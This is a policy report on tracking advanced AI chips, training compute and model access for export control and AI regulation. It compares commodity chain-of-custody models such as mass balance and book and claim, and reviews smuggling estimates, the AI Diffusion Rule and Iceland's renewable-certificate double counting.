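# Tracking AI chips, training compute and model access with certificates and chain-of-custody records

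## What a tracking scheme has to establish

Tracking AI hardware means recording where advanced AI chips are, who uses them and how much computation goes into training a model. Officials who enforce export controls and researchers who work on AI regulation want such a record. Some proposals borrow their method from commodity certification, which lets a furniture maker show that its timber came from a well-managed forest. Under such a scheme, somebody registers each chip, every holder passes the record on with the chip, and auditors compare the record with what they find in the data center.

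### From designer to tenant

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor used to train and run AI models. Most of the chips in dispute are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. GPUs began as parts for drawing 3D scenes in video games, as Gulf News' *Nvidia scandal* recounts. They suit AI because a neural network spends nearly all of its time multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do thousands of these operations at once. The most important chips here are the H100 and H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation.

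Nvidia designs these chips and pays others to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (contract chip manufacturer), prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Hopper and Blackwell chips both use its 4-nanometer process, according to the think tank IFP. A packager, often TSMC itself, cuts up the wafer and mounts the silicon next to stacks of fast memory. Server makers then build the finished accelerators into machines. Some of this work happens in the Malaysian state of Johor. TrendForce (2025) reported that the Taiwanese firm Wiwynn and the American firm Super Micro both have capacity there, with Super Micro able to produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. The machines then go to a cloud company, either directly or through a reseller. The cloud company installs them in its own or someone else's data center and rents them to tenants.

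By the end of that chain, a chip's owner, the operator of the building that houses it and its user can be separate firms in separate countries. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that the company requires its direct customers to obey export controls but sees very little past them, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer" when asked how chips ended up in China.

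A record that covers only servers also can't show where chips go after a holder takes them out. Chips usually cross borders inside servers. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes servers that hold a handful of chips, weigh several thousand pounds and are about as large as a refrigerator. Gulf News relays a report by The Information that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on thousands of chips that somebody had dismantled overseas and carried into China.

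### An object, a quantity, and something one can share

A chip is in one place at a time, and an auditor can count chips one by one. Nuclear material inspectors call the counting of discrete, identifiable objects "item accounting".

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It has no separate pieces to track, so it calls for bulk accounting, which means measuring a quantity. After a training run, little evidence of it remains except logs, a power bill and the model.

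Access is even harder to track, because people can rent time on distant chips or send questions to a model over the internet without any goods moving. Someone can also obtain a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, while the original holder keeps them. A chain of custody records who held a thing at each stage, and it was never meant for things that two people can hold at once.

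A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The total work in a training run is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The fastest version of the H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. If it sustains 40 percent of that peak, a plausible figure that varies a good deal between runs, it performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 H100s for a little over three months.

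A complete list of chips gives only an upper limit on training compute. A developer with 30,000 chips could spend months using them to answer users' questions, or to train five smaller models for five clients instead of one large model.

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of one chip's peak speed that takes account of the length of the numbers it works on:

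TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The rules count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, use the bit length that gives the highest TPP, and exclude the higher speeds that makers advertise for tables full of zeros. At 16 bits, the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 gives about the same result. Multiplying by bit length prevents a maker from lowering a chip's TPP by quoting its speed on longer numbers. Under the US rules of October 2023, a TPP of 4,800 was enough to put a data-center chip under the strictest controls. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

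Analysts who add up the computing power of different chips mostly use another measure, the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines it as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. The measure ignores memory and software, which matter a great deal in practice, but ChinaTalk uses it for lack of a better one.

### Certificates, registries and attestation

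The word "certificate" has two meanings in this field that are easy to confuse. In the ordinary sense, a certificate is an issuer's statement that a unit, shipment or quantity has a stated property. For example, GZERO Media reports that Nvidia already requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines, and to accept inspections. The reliability of such a certificate depends on the honesty of the person who signs it and the diligence of whoever checks it.

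A device certificate is a short file, signed by the manufacturer, that ties a public key to a particular chip's identity. The manufacturer puts the matching secret key inside the chip. Anyone can check the manufacturer's signature, and another device can't pose as the chip without the secret key. In attestation, a verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign the number along with a report of its state, such as which firmware it is running. Chips from the leading makers already have many of the necessary features, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Google, for example, remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

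A valid attestation shows that a particular chip responded to a request. It doesn't show who owns or is renting the chip or, by itself, which country the chip is in.

A chip registry would be a database with an entry for each chip, recording its owner, location and transfers. The custody model, which is the rule for whether certified goods must stay apart from uncertified ones, determines how closely each entry must be tied to a particular physical chip.

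### Who wants the record, and for what

Export control creates the most pressing need for tracking. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules. CNAS observed in late 2024 that neither exporters nor BIS had any reliable way to know who held a chip after export. Enforcement relied on a blacklist of named companies, but a smuggler could set up a new shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. In one case, a smuggler founded a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center for inspectors to see, and then shipped them to China.

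A chip's presence in China no longer shows that it was diverted. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed exports of chips up to the level of the H200 case by case (IFP, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, 2026), so an H200 in Shanghai may be there lawfully. Diversion means movement to a place, owner or use that the export authorization does not allow, and an inspector can't tell what the authorization allows by looking at the chip. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require verification of chips' locations, and in November 2026 BIS extended its controls toward remote use. According to Gulf News, the earlier controls restricted where a chip was shipped but not who used it.

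Domestic regulators, by contrast, need to know how much compute was used to train a model and which developer trained it, because some laws attach duties to models above a compute threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Who owns the chips hardly matters for applying these thresholds.

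An international agreement on AI development would also need some way for each side to check the other. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through compute. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, large clusters of chips are easy to detect, their owners can deny others access, their capacity is measurable, and a handful of firms control key steps in making them. The paper explores an international chip registry, among other mechanisms, and includes an appendix on the analogy with uranium. A registry would have to meet a higher standard for an agreement than for the other purposes, because a state that meant to cheat would leave its extra chips off the list, and even perfectly accurate entries for the listed chips would not reveal them.

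The case has weaknesses, several of which Sastry and colleagues raise themselves. Records of who computes what can expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and some dangerous specialized models need little compute. CNAS adds that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, so a control meant to limit capabilities has to cover smaller amounts of hardware every year.

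### How many chips have already gone astray

In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson said that authorities and the press had identified "insignificant diversion" of its products, according to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*. Infobae reports that the same statement called the amount a drop in the ocean compared with the computing capacity China already has. But on 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said Nvidia itself had complied with the law.

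*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI data research group Epoch AI, gives the most careful public estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. It estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate for the number of actual chips is about 466,000. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

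Epoch's estimate combines two calculations. For diversion, its researchers listed every public allegation from indictments and journalism, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted that total for claims that might be false, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. For resale, they multiplied the number of vendors in China's gray market by the volume each one moves. They ran both calculations many times with random draws for the uncertain inputs, which gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, and blended the results.

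To scale up to this estimate, Epoch used a detection rate of between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25. It based that rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud because no one has measured the rate for chips. Two cases, the alleged diversion of servers by Super Micro employees and the alleged shortfall at a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents on the list of allegations. Epoch acknowledges that the blending also narrows the final range, so the evidence for the lower bound of 290,000 is weaker than the range suggests.

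CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch's median for that year is 169,000. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch modeled the resale half of its estimate on the CNAS one. A third estimate, by a ChinaTalk analyst, also started from the CNAS figure.

Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) go much further in *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Part of their case is that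 China reports 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Goods that pass through a third country create this kind of gap, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them.

The customs category for these servers also covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. SemiAnalysis answers that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which fits a machine full of AI chips. That is a fair point, but SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data and gives no range or chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divides the 1.5 gigawatts by the power rating of a single chip to get 1.5 to 2.1 million GPUs. The number is lower if the 1.5 gigawatts include cooling and the rest of the server.

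At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only what it could document. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought within about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It believes the true volume is almost certainly larger.

These numbers are all estimates, but they make Nvidia's word "insignificant" hard to defend. Nvidia's comparison was with China's capacity, and Epoch's median is roughly a third of that. Even the lower bound is about a fifth. The median could reasonably be called small as a share of the world's AI compute, where it is about 3 percent.

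Better records should narrow the range, and the Megaspeed case gives some idea of how much to expect from them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) covers most of the case. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and announced it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without giving a number. In November 2026, Huang said it had "counted every one". Weeks later, according to a House committee's account in Mint, he indicated that he did not know how many accelerators Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies any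 smuggling, and the government has blacklisted it without publishing evidence that it diverted chips.

These were discrete objects held by one customer, and the manufacturer itself was looking for them. Training compute and remote access will be harder to track. A tracking scheme has to establish how often its records are correct when they list a chip, a quantity of compute or a user as accounted for, and how anyone would know.

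## Choosing a custody model and the claims it can support

Designers of a tracking scheme have to decide what they want to claim before they decide how to keep records. A record that is good enough to support the claim "this operator owns 6,000 chips with lawful papers" may be useless for supporting the claim "this chip has lawful papers". The custody model sets which goods may be mixed, which limits what a holder may claim about them afterwards.

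The usual vocabulary comes from ISO 22095, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2020. Its five models are identity preserved, segregated, controlled blending, mass balance, and book and claim. Further parts followed in 2026, including one on mass balance and one on book and claim. BSI's *Chain of custody* (2026), the British edition of the part on book and claim, came out on 31 January.

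The guides that explain these models cover goods like steel, cocoa and wheat, and none specifically proposes book and claim for AI chips. Applying the models to chips is this report's own reasoning from their definitions, and the people who wrote the guides may not endorse it.

### One ledger, five models

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips at two sites, and an auditor has individually certified that 6,000 of them reached the operator through authorized sales. All 4,000 chips at Site A are certified, but only 2,000 of the 6,000 at Site B are, and nobody can say how the other 4,000 got there.

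Commodity rules need one adjustment for data centers, because a data center keeps its chips. A mill's auditor compares the wheat that came in with the flour that went out. For a data center, the nearest equivalent to output is the set of chips that the operator presents to a regulator or paying customer as certified.

Identity preserved is the strictest model. The United Nations Transparency Protocol's *Chain of Custody*, part of a no-longer-maintained version of a UN specification for digital trade records, illustrates it with single-origin coffee. Beans from one farm are kept apart from all others, even equally certified beans grown elsewhere. For chips, the record would have a line for each certified chip, with its serial number, site and the sale it came from. It would list 4,000 chips at site A and 2,000 at site B, and the operator could say which sale any listed chip came from.

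According to the protocol, this is one of the most expensive models because it requires separation and unit-by-unit identification at every stage. Cost should matter less for chips, because each chip keeps its own serial number even in a shared rack, whereas two sacks of coffee can't be separated once mixed. Much of the usual case for looser models rests on the expense of keeping goods apart, so that case starts out weaker for chips.

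In the segregated model, certified goods from different sources may mix with each other but never with uncertified goods. A chocolate maker can pool beans from several certified farms and still sell entirely certified chocolate, though it can no longer say which farm the beans came from. Site B would move its 2,000 certified chips into a locked hall, and the record would cover what enters and leaves the hall. The operator could claim that every chip in the hall has lawful papers, without knowing which papers belong to which chip. The site totals are the same as before.

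Controlled blending lets certified and uncertified goods mix in a known proportion that holds in every part of the output. If site B keeps its chips in 100 racks of 60 and puts exactly 20 certified chips in each, it can claim that every rack is one-third certified. Blending suits cement because every bag from a well-mixed batch has the same composition. A single chip can't be one-third certified, so a customer who rents one knows only that it has a one-in-three chance of being certified.

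Under mass balance, certified and uncertified goods may mix in any proportion, as long as the amount sold as certified doesn't exceed the certified amount that came in. In the UN protocol's example, a mill grinds 40 tons of organic wheat with 60 tons of ordinary wheat. It may sell up to 40 tons of the flour as organic, regardless of which wheat is in each bag. The mill records quantities and the period over which they have to balance. A buyer of "organic" flour learns that the mill took in an equal amount of organic wheat.

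Book and claim removes the last connection between the goods and the claim. A producer books its certified output as credits in a registry and sells the goods as uncertified. Someone else buys the credits and applies them to other uncertified goods. The record covers the credits from issue to cancellation, and certified and uncertified goods may mix freely. The buyer's claim means that someone produced the certified quantity and that nobody else is claiming it.

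### Averages, credits and site boundaries

Mass balance is the hardest of the five models to define. Straub, Fraser and colleagues (2026) identify seven design decisions within it in *Market instruments explained*, a NewClimate Institute briefing on corporate emissions accounting. These include which goods may enter the pool, the period over which the books must balance, how many sites share one set of books, and how to allocate the certified property across the output. A pool with a minimum standard for entry is called a "controlled mass balance", which is easy to confuse with controlled blending.

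The rolling-average method, one of two in the ISO standard, gives every unit of output the same certified share, calculated over a set period. If each site keeps its own books, site A reports 100 percent and site B reports 33 percent. If the two sites share one set of books, both report 60 percent, so site A declares 2,400 certified chips and site B declares 3,600.

The averaging period also introduces an error. Suppose site B's 2,000 certified chips leave on 1 July and 2,000 uncertified chips replace them. At the end of July, a twelve-month average would still show a certified share of about 31 percent, although the true share is zero. Straub and colleagues list balancing windows from an hour to a year. An hour would suit a scheme meant to detect departing chips, but a year would be too long.

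In the credit method, the operator gets one credit for each certified unit and can assign it to any unit. If each site keeps its own books, site B has 2,000 credits for 6,000 chips. The operator can assign all 2,000 to the chips it rents to the one customer who asks about certification, even if none of those chips is certified.

With shared books, the operator has a pool of 6,000 credits and assigns them all to site B, which has 6,000 chips. The record then shows every chip at site B as certified and none at site A. The total of 6,000 is correct, and the operator has used no credit twice. Yet the record is wrong about 8,000 of the 10,000 chips, because it lists 4,000 uncertified chips as certified and 4,000 certified chips as uncertified. An inspector who used it to look for uncertified chips would go to site A, where all the chips are certified.

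*Cemented in reality*, a leaflet by ECOS, a Brussels environmental group that works on standards, describes the same maneuver with cement. An imaginary company installs carbon capture at its Swedish plant and captures half of its emissions. It could report that all the plant's cement is 50 percent cleaner. Instead, it declares half the cement "net zero" and the rest ordinary. It then moves the net-zero credits to its German plant, which sells regular cement to a builder as net zero, while the Swedish plant sells its own cement as regular. ECOS recommends segregation and would reject certificates without a direct link to the product.

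Straub and colleagues describe two main arguments that supporters make for mass balance. The first is that segregation in a long and opaque supply chain can cost so much that it takes money away from the improvement itself. The second is that a steelmaker that has replaced one of several furnaces can't charge much extra for steel that is slightly cleaner on average, but it can charge a premium for a portion sold as low-carbon and put the money into the next furnace. Critics answer that a company could then clean up only the site that is cheapest to clean up and market the result everywhere.

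Neither argument applies well to export papers. Chips are easy to tell apart, and nobody certifies lawful sales to finance more of them. Export control is more like the rules against deforestation. Straub and colleagues explain that many people consider segregation necessary under those rules because the aim is to keep the offending goods off the market altogether. The European Union's April 2026 guidance on its deforestation law accepts only certain types of mass balance.

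Straub and colleagues describe an abuse they call stacked attribution, in which a company adds up partial improvements from several inputs and credits them all to one product, which then looks better than anything that went into it. Their example is Kobe Steel, which advertises a steel with a 100 percent cut in carbon dioxide although it still makes the steel with coal and only partly substitutes a cleaner form of iron. The same thing could happen by accident in a chip scheme. Suppose an inspector has confirmed the location of 1,000 chips and the ownership of 1,000 different chips. A careless record-keeper could combine the two results and report 1,000 fully verified chips, although no chip has passed both checks.

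The ISO standard doesn't rule this out. In a shorter post on mass balance, the NewClimate Institute points out that ISO's definition of the credit method could cover both a fair allocation after a real change of technology and a heavily exaggerated stack. A law that required only "ISO mass balance" for chips would not settle whether site B may claim 6,000. The drafters would also have to specify the site boundary, the averaging period and the rule for attaching credits.

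### Book and claim in practice

The UN protocol uses the example of a wheat farmer to show how credits are issued, traded and retired. A certifier inspects the farm, confirms that its wheat is carbon-neutral, and uses regional yields, the farm's area and satellite images to set a ceiling of 1,000 tons for the coming harvest. The farmer harvests 75 tons and receives 75 credits. A miller in another region buys 10 of them, and the registry revokes those 10 credits and issues new ones to the miller. The miller grinds 10 tons of ordinary wheat, retires the credits so that nobody can use them again, and sells 10 tons of flour as carbon-neutral.

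Our operator could do the same by selling all 6,000 credits to a company abroad with 6,000 undocumented chips. The company would then report 6,000 certified chips, and the operator would report none. The table shows how the ledger changes under each model.

| Model | Site A claims | Site B claims | What a customer learns about one chip at site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | 4,000 listed chips | 2,000 listed chips | Whether it has papers, and from which sale |
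| Segregated | 4,000 | 2,000, in a separate hall | Whether it has papers |
| Controlled blending | 4,000, nothing to blend | One-third of every rack | A one-in-three chance |
| Rolling average, separate books | 100 percent | 33 percent | The site's average over the period |
| Rolling average, shared books | 60 percent (2,400) | 60 percent (3,600) | The operator's average over the period |
| Credit method, separate books | 4,000 | 2,000 of the operator's choosing | Nothing reliable |
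| Credit method, shared books | 0 | 6,000 | Nothing reliable |
| Book and claim, all credits sold | 0 | 0 (a foreign buyer claims 6,000) | Nothing |

Every row is consistent with a total of 6,000 certified chips. An auditor who checks only totals can't distinguish a record that identifies every chip correctly from one that misidentifies most of them.

### When a decoupled credit can be true

Some simple bookkeeping shows which claims survive this treatment. Let *x* be the certified quantity that a holder physically has, and *c* the credits it has bought minus the credits it has sold. The holder reports

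*r* = *x* + *c*

When one holder buys a credit, another loses it, so *c* adds up to zero over all holders, and the reported quantities have the same total as the physical ones. In the two-site ledger with shared books, *x* is 4,000 at site A and 2,000 at site B, *c* is −4,000 and +4,000, and *r* is 0 and 6,000. Trade can change the quantity reported at each site but not the total, so only claims that depend on the total alone stay true whatever trades take place.

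That gives a test with three conditions. First, the property must add up across units, or the total is meaningless. Second, it must not matter where the units are or who has them, because trade makes that information unreliable. Third, each claim must be cancelled once used, and the seller must give up whatever the buyer gains, or *c* no longer adds up to zero. A good registry can handle cancellation, but no registry can guarantee the other two conditions, which depend on the claim's purpose.

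Credits can't support claims about chip location. The chips in a country can be meaningfully totaled, but an export authorization allows a particular chip to go to a particular place. A lawfully held chip in Texas doesn't make a diverted chip in Shenzhen lawful, even if the Texan owner sells the credit and the registry retires it correctly. Credits can't support claims about ownership either, because BIS authorizes a sale to a named buyer and has reasons to care who that buyer is. A credit scheme for either property would produce misattribution whenever it worked as intended, meaning that it would credit a chip to a place or holder that doesn't have it.

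Tradable certificates may work for a limit on total compute. FLOP can be summed across companies, and if the only aim is to limit the amount of AI training in the world, it doesn't matter which company does less. Emissions trading rests on the same reasoning, since a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted.

Compute is a worse fit, however, because it matters who holds it. Suppose three developers share an annual limit of 3 × 10^26 FLOP equally, and one buys out the other two. The total stays the same, but that developer can now do a training run three times as large as anyone could before. This would matter to a regulator worried about the most capable model or about one firm pulling ahead of the rest, and to two rival states in an agreement to restrain each other.

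A threshold on a single training run fails because the relevant quantity is the size of one run. Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP add up to 10^26 FLOP, but they produce ten smaller models, and nobody can combine them afterwards into the model that one run of 10^26 would have produced. A developer who exceeds a limit on individual runs can't make up for it by buying unused allowance from nine others. The reverse also holds. Ten developers who each spend 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a model all stay below the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, although together they use nine times that level. (Whether several runs count as the training of one model is a separate question, which the counting rules have to settle.)

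### Permits to build and permits to compute

Larsen and colleagues (2026) propose a future they call "Plan A", which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes. Countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the total production of robots and compute. Governments would auction permits to build either one, and companies could trade the permits freely. The revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

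Unlike the credits in the ledger, a permit of this kind gives its buyer the right to build a set amount and does not certify that a particular chip has lawful papers. If the permits add up to the cap and every company stays within its own, total production stays within the cap, so trading permits does no harm. The authorities still have to measure what each company builds, because one company that hides production beyond its permits can push the total over the cap.

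Applying the permit to construction makes measurement easier, because inspectors can count chips as they leave a handful of factories. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that requiring companies to buy the permits before they build also makes tax evasion harder, especially when the zones are closely monitored. Plan A also handles location through the zones and quantity through the permits, which agrees with the test.

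A cap on the number of chips built limits computation only loosely, because a chip count gives only an upper limit on the work the chips do. The wheat certifier's 1,000-ton ceiling is a similar physical limit, which exposes impossible claims but doesn't establish the real figure. If the chip cap applies to each year's production, the total stock of chips also keeps growing.

Permits for computation itself would control the quantity more directly, but the authorities would then need a reliable way to meter every permit holder's training and other workloads. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also observes that under Plan A a narrow group of owners keeps the compute, and only the proceeds are spread more widely. Anyone who objects to concentration would see this as the second condition failing in practice. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes cap-and-trade for different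 goals, accessibility and sustainability, and cites the carbon markets of California and the European Union. Trading may suit those goals better because they don't depend on the size of the largest training run.

Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" to mean physical limits on the networking between chips, with no trading involved. These limits restrict how many chips can work closely together, which constrains the size of a single run in a way that permits for total compute can't.

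### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government came close to running a compute ledger for most of the world. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, with an effective date of 13 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compares the rule to the rationing that the Allies adopted in the First World War. The United States and its closest partners had almost free access to advanced chips. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo had none. Dozens of countries in a middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each received an allocation.

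Each middle-tier country, whatever its size, could receive the same total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume in favor of granting a license up to that amount and against granting one beyond it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned of a race between importers in the same country for the remaining quota.

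A country could hold more chips than its allocation covered. A company with good security and few ties to embargoed countries could apply to become a "validated end user" and receive an allocation of its own. A middle-tier company's allocation began at 633 million TPP per country in early 2025 and rose to just over 5 billion by 2027, more than six times the allocation for the whole country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips under these company allocations would not count toward the host country's total. A license exception also covered up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

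If a country used up its 790 million TPP and also hosted two such companies at their 2027 limits, it would have about 11 billion TPP within its borders. The country ledger would show 7 percent of that. Even if the ledger had no errors, a reader who took it for the country's total computing power would be mistaken.

BIS also planned to publish a running table of each country's allocation and the "TPP licensed to date". But the rule limited the installed base, meaning the chips actually in the country, which a count of licenses only approximates because a licensed chip may never ship or may leave a year later. To keep the count accurate, BIS would have had to add arrivals and subtract departures and broken chips. For company allocations, BIS wanted the chips' owner to apply, even if other firms ran the building or used the computing power.

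The test shows why these allocations had to be quotas rather than tradable credits. TPP can be summed across chips, and the rule didn't restrict which site within a country a chip went to, so an operator could pool the records of all its Polish sites without harm. But the rule limited each country separately. If our operator's site A were in Poland and site B in India, shared books would let it report its chips in whichever country had quota left, regardless of where the chips actually were.

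The ledger never went into use. In May 2025, near the end of the 120 days companies had been given to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, but kept the worldwide reach of the controls over chips made abroad with American technology, along with an exception for chip manufacturing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule as stating that the old one "has never been enforced". So there is no evidence on whether BIS could have kept the country totals accurate.

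The November 2026 rule has a different threshold, which again raises the question of shared books. It requires a license when a data center provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP, about 750 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exemption was more than twice as large. BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers" that share workloads, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two connected buildings.

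A regulator choosing a site boundary has to consider whether the operator wants the reported figure to be high or low. In the certified-chip ledger, the operator wanted a high number at site B and could use shared books to borrow from site A. Here the operator wants a low number, so separate books would be the loophole.

### Where tracing is impossible

Book and claim has serious defenders who object to its usual place at the bottom of the ranking. A NewClimate Institute post argues that book and claim and mass balance serve different purposes, and that calling book and claim a weaker version of mass balance makes poor mass-balance schemes look better than they are. Nobody can follow electricity through a grid from a wind farm to a particular factory, so the only alternative to certificates is no attribution at all. Farm goods that pass through many hands and mix at each stage are similarly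 hard to trace.

Book and claim can also help when buyers can't yet get a product. Few airports have sustainable aviation fuel, and hauling it to the rest would cost money and cause emissions. With book and claim, an airline or freight customer can pay for the fuel where it is available. Small farmers can also earn a premium this way even if the local mill keeps no records, according to the UN protocol.

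Chips themselves don't qualify on the first ground, because they are discrete objects with serial numbers. Breaks in their custody trail are often deliberate, and if the registry filled those gaps with credits from well-documented chips, it would hide the cases that export officials want to find.

Rented computation looks more like electricity, because a large cloud company sends each job to whichever chips are free and the customer can't tell which ones did the work. But the company's scheduling software has to track where it sends each job, so a record exists or could exist, which isn't true of electricity. The obstacle to tracing the work is confidentiality, which calls for an auditor with access to the logs more than for a market in credits.

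The financing argument does apply to chips, within limits. A company could pay a distant data center to fit the center's chips with equipment for location checks and receive a credit in return. The company could then truthfully say that it paid for the verification of 1,000 chips, but not that its own chips are verified, and buyers of credits have an obvious interest in blurring that difference. Even the claim to have paid for verification needs some proof that it wouldn't have happened without the payment. The NewClimate Institute cites evidence that short-term purchases of renewable electricity certificates haven't reliably led to new supply.

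The main problem it identifies with bookkeeping is on the seller's side. After a producer sells the green credit, everyone further down the chain should use a correspondingly worse figure for the physical goods. In practice, many companies use industry averages and never learn that the credit was sold. The distortion is small while certified goods are rare and grows as they become common. In the ledger, after the operator sells its 6,000 credits abroad, site A still has 4,000 chips with genuine papers on file. A customer there who looks at the papers will conclude in good faith that the chips are certified, and so will the foreign buyer's customers.

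## How certificates have failed in other trades

For years, power producers in Iceland sold renewable electricity certificates to buyers abroad while Icelandic aluminum smelters claimed the same electricity. Published statistics show roughly how much was claimed twice.

### Two claims on Iceland's electricity

European producers of renewable electricity receive a certificate, called a guarantee of origin, for each megawatt-hour they generate, and they can sell it separately from the power. A supplier elsewhere buys the guarantee, cancels it, and tells its customers that their electricity is renewable. The Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB) runs the hub that connects the national registries. Iceland takes part, although no cable connects its grid to the rest of Europe.

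AIB's *Compliance Assessment of Landsnet* (2023) compares guarantees with electricity in Iceland, where the grid operator, Landsnet, also runs the registry. In 2021 Iceland generated 19.6 terawatt-hours (TWh), nearly all of it from hydropower and geothermal heat. The registry recorded exports of guarantees for 14.8 TWh and cancellations inside the country for 3.6 TWh. Three aluminum smelters and nine data centers used about 13.7 TWh, which AIB's panel estimated from their share of consumption in 2019. Every smelter and data center that the panel looked into advertised 100 percent renewable power. The exports and these claims add up to 28.5 TWh, about 45 percent more than the country generated. Even if the smelters and data centers had received every guarantee cancelled in Iceland, they would have had no guarantees for 10.1 TWh of the electricity they used.

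The overlap also appears at a single hydropower station, which Landsvirkjun, the state-owned power company, built in the east of the country to supply a smelter owned by the American company Alcoa. The smelter used about 4.6 TWh in 2021. Running at full power all year, the station would have generated about 6 TWh, leaving 1.4 TWh for anyone else. Yet registries in Germany and Flanders took in guarantees for 1.87 TWh of its output that year. The panel cautions that both sites also connect to the national grid, so nobody can strictly assign the station's power to the smelter.

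The guarantee system has a correction for this problem, called residual-mix accounting. Customers without guarantees must be told that they receive whatever mix of sources is left after the guarantees are sold. Iceland adopted it in 2012, after the Flemish energy regulator blocked Icelandic guarantees because suppliers were selling them and still calling the remaining electricity renewable. For 2021, the official mix for Icelandic consumers was 63 percent fossil, 24 percent nuclear and 13 percent renewable.

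These figures correctly offset the exports, though they look absurd because Iceland has no nuclear plants. If German customers claim Icelandic hydropower, someone in Iceland has to be assigned coal and nuclear power instead. In the two-site ledger, this keeps the credits bought and sold adding up to zero. But Landsnet suggested to the panel that suppliers didn't use the official mix in practice, or that consumers ignored it.

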